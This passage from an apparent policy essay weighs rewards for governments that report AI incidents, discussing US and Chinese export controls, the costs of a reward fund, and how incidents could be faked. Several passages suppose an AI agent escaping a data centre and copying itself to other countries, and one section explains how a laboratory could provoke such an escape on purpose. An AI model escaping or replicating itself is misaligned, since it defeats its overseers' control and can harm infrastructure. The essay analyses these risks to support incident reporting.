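Both frontier AI states have recently made it harder to offer compute or technology as rewards. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban by renting chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must identify who is using their chips.

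According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, and the reward of 10,000 would be about 13 times the limit. Washington writes the rules and could in principle license such a reward, but it would be giving a rival the computing power it had just acted to withhold.

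The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts some American-owned users, so an American cloud company could more easily provide compute as a reward from its own data centre in Malaysia than sell chips to a Malaysian company.

For countries like these, a faster licence could itself be a reward, and the United States would give up very little by granting it. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could impose trade controls and then offer to relax them in return for agreements that mainly serve its own interests. A country that got chips only by reporting incidents might reasonably see the arrangement as pressure.

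The same rule may also make some governments more reluctant to report. Suppose an agent escapes from a data centre in Malaysia where a Chinese company has been renting more compute than the rule allows without a licence. If Malaysia reports the escape, it reveals the rental, and the data centre could lose its supply of chips. C is then much larger than the damage from the incident alone. The United States could promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, but it would be hard to persuade members of Congress who think the controls are already too weak.

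China's controls are still a draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October proposal covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict overseas deployment of models that contain them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical information systems. If such an agent escaped, sending a copy abroad for analysis could count as a banned export.

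Access through a programming interface may offer a way round this, because the draft does not cover it. Such an interface lets outsiders send a model requests without getting a copy of it, so foreign specialists could test the agent's behaviour, though they could not examine how it worked inside. The November rule formally removed an earlier American control on exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but an American developer would still be very reluctant to send them to a foreign investigator.

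These controls do not rule out offering patches, warnings or money, but an offer of chips would bring the whole technology dispute into the talks on incidents. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating those talks like an arms-control negotiation over limits on AI models. That seems right for a first agreement, because a simple promise to warn is easier to keep when it does not depend on a settlement over chips.

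### Whether rewards would be worth the money

Early warning of an AI incident could be very valuable, since an agent can copy itself to other countries within hours. A fund that pays for warnings can therefore justify its cost even if it changes few governments' decisions. Suppose states promptly report half of all serious incidents without a reward, and 80 percent when each report earns $280 million. The fund pays an average of $224 million per incident, including payments to states that would have reported anyway. The reward produces early warnings in an additional 30 percent of incidents, so the fund breaks even if each additional warning prevents about $750 million of damage. A single attack on a large power grid could cost more than that.

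Evidence from other reporting systems also gives some support for rewards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that such systems may work better when those who report share an interest in reducing the risk, or when the law offers them protection or other incentives. Governments share an interest in stopping an escaped agent, but they have much less interest in admitting that a national company let a rival steal its model. A reward could matter most for reports of such thefts, which the US–China channel does little to encourage.

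Many people would object to paying the country where the incident began while the victims are still repairing the damage. The objection is partly about fairness and partly practical, because voters and legislatures have to approve the money. A government might also doubt that it would be paid. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests placing valuable resources in escrow so that either side would lose a lot by breaking its promise. It also warns that such methods may stop working if one country's AI becomes so powerful that the country can break any agreement without losing much.

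### Faked and provoked incidents

AI incidents are unusually easy to stage. A government would find it difficult and dangerous to start a disease outbreak to get a grant, but a laboratory can give an agent a task that is easier to complete by escaping, run it in a badly secured test environment and wait for it to break out. The escape and its logs would both be real. Health workers could confirm a smallpox case by examining the patient, but no similar test can distinguish an AI accident from a staged one.

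The risk depends on how the fund sets its payments. If it pays a flat $240 million for any confirmed incident, a laboratory that would lose only $17 million by disclosing one could gain $223 million by producing it. If it pays 28 percent of verified losses, the same laboratory gets less than $5 million and is still worse off than if nothing had happened, so it would have to inflate its losses more than threefold to make a profit. Paying in proportion to losses is much safer, but it is slower and gives no extra reward for catching an incident while the damage is still small. A modest fixed bonus for speed could restore some of that incentive, provided it stayed well below the cost of disclosing even a minor incident.

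Victims could also cheat. A government might leave a poorly protected server online as bait, let a foreign AI agent break in and then claim compensation. It would gain little if the fund paid only for documented repairs, and the developer's records might show how easy the target had been. Technical help is harder to abuse, because a country that has staged an incident doesn't need specialists to investigate it and has some reason to keep them away.

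Developers could also register their riskiest tests with an outside body beforehand, and the fund could refuse rewards for incidents in unregistered tests. Staging an escape would then leave a record of who had planned the test and which safeguards they had removed. But a military laboratory would probably refuse to register its tests, so its government could not expect a reward for reporting an escape from one.
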